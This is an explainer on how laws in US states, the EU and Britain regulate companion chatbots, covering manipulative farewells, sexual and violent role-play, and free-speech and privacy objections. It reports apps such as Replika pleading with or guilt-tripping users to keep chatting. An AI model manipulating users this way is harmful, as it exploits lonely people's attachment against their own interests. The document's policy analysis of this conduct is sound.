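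No state law in force in December 2026 clearly forbids a companion chatbot from pleading with an adult to keep chatting. In California, a chatbot may beg a 34-year-old user every night not to go to bed, provided he isn't misled into thinking it is human. An earlier version of California's SB 243, described in a July 2025 analysis by the state legislature, would have banned reward systems that encourage addictive engagement, but the final law dropped that ban.

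New York's new law will protect some adults by accident. Companies may offer "unsafe" features, which include emotional appeals and flattery, only to users they have established are adults. From January, adults in New York should therefore get a companion without these features until they pass an age check.

The EU's AI Act covers adults, but its test for banned manipulation is demanding. To be banned, a system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The few seconds a night that Dan might lose to Mia's pleas are hardly significant harm. A regulator would have a stronger case against a companion that persuaded a depressed user to cut off friends. The Act separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities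 because of their age, disability or social or economic situation, but loneliness alone may not qualify.

Europe's ordinary consumer law may fit better. It bans aggressive commercial practices that use undue influence to push people into decisions they wouldn't otherwise make, and the European Commission's guidance counts continuing to use a service as such a decision. A regulator could argue that making a user feel guilty for logging off at bedtime is an aggressive practice, but nobody is known to have tested this argument against a companion app.

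In the United States, the FTC could use its general power against unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots, protect children and make money from engagement. AI Standard of Care's *Companion chatbots* lists them as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The makers of Replika, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz were not on the list, although all four apps produced manipulative farewells in the study.

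The FTC appears to have published no findings from the inquiry. It subpoenaed two AI developers in October 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, but that investigation seems to be separate.

Researchers could test the new state laws cheaply by sending the same goodbyes to the same apps from accounts registered to 15-year-olds in Oregon and in a state without such a law, before and after 1 January. If manipulative farewells became less common only in Oregon, the law would be the likely reason. If they became less common in both states, companies might have found it easier to apply one set of rules everywhere, which would be even better for users.

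### Violent and sexual role-play

Most of the rules on sexual content protect minors. SB 243 requires reasonable measures to stop companions from showing known minors sexually explicit images or directly telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Its wording doesn't clearly cover sexual role-play in text, but Washington's rule does because it includes "suggestive dialogue". SB 1119 will bar companions from expressing romantic interest in a child.

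A few laws address violence towards others. A Hawaii law signed in July prohibits companion chatbots from generating content that encourages harming others, according to Hawaii Public Radio's *Green approves bills that crack down on artificial intelligence* (2026). Connecticut and Rhode Island require crisis protocols to cover threats to others as well as suicide, according to MultiState. Rules like these would have been relevant to Jaswant Singh Chail's conversations with Replika.

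Britain's Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with one another, and carries fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue. Ofcom, the regulator, says this includes chatbots that users create and publish for others, as on Character.AI. A private companion like Replika's can fall outside the Act's duties, even though it may do the same things. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap by applying the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

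That would not stop a typical rape role-play between an adult and a chatbot. Britain's offence of possessing extreme pornography applies to images, and the Online Safety Act's age-check rule for companies that publish their own pornography excludes text-only material. Lawmakers wrote both rules before people could write role-play scenes with software.

None of these laws requires a companion chatbot to refuse abuse aimed at itself. They protect users and other people, and nobody has shown that abusing a chatbot makes adults more dangerous, so a legal duty to refuse would be hard to justify for adults. Companies can still choose to penalise abuse, but there is no public evidence that the penalties Replika planned in 2023 worked.

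Harassment complaints fell after Replika introduced restrictions in 2023. This is the best evidence that a product change can reduce harm, but the restrictions also left some users grieving.

### The objections

Free speech is the most serious legal objection in the United States. When the user is a minor, New York's law bars a chatbot from expressing opinions, flattering the user or playing a fictional human, all of which are restrictions on content. The law could cover a history app in which Abraham Lincoln gives his views on slavery. Gluck warns that Oregon's limits on simulated emotion may also raise First Amendment problems. New York's law has a clause that would keep the rest in force if a judge struck down one part, but Oregon's does not.

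Supporters can reply that much of this regulation concerns how a product works more than the ideas it expresses. A limit on notifications or a duty to provide a crisis line applies whatever opinions a character expresses. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornographic websites in 2025, which helps the case for checks on sexual companions but is less relevant to ordinary conversation. Narrower rules have a better chance in court, so a ban on guilt-tripping children who say goodbye is much easier to defend than a ban on flattery.

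Age checks can also damage privacy, particularly on apps where people discuss sex and mental illness. A leak that connected real names to those chats would be disastrous for some users. New York's deletion rule and its alternatives to government ID reduce this risk but don't remove it, because a company still has to collect some information before deleting it. Crisis detection also intrudes on privacy, since software has to examine private messages to find the dangerous ones. That may be acceptable when the software only triggers a helpline notice, but it is harder to accept when the software alerts a parent the child fears. SB 1119 sensibly makes an exception if telling the parent could put the child at serious risk.

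Adults might reasonably say that they want a jealous or clingy companion and that the state should leave them alone. A rule could respect this by requiring manipulative farewells to be off by default and letting adults switch them on, which would at least make the choice deliberate. De Freitas argues in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* that people "might not have as much autonomy as they think", because users don't recognise some social cues as design features. His own experiments only partly support this, because participants did find the hint more manipulative than a neutral reply.

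The last objection is that restrictions take support away from people who have little else. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, note reported benefits for loneliness and mental health. Even brief relief can matter late at night. This is a good argument against banning companions outright, but a weak one against stopping them from pleading with users to stay, because a chatbot can say a warm goodbye without taking support away.

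It is also a reason to regulate how companies withdraw companions. Figueroa (2026) describes a group of women who suffered psychological distress when a "boyfriend app" abruptly closed. Character.AI gave its teenage users about four weeks' notice. None of the state laws in the table requires companies to give notice.
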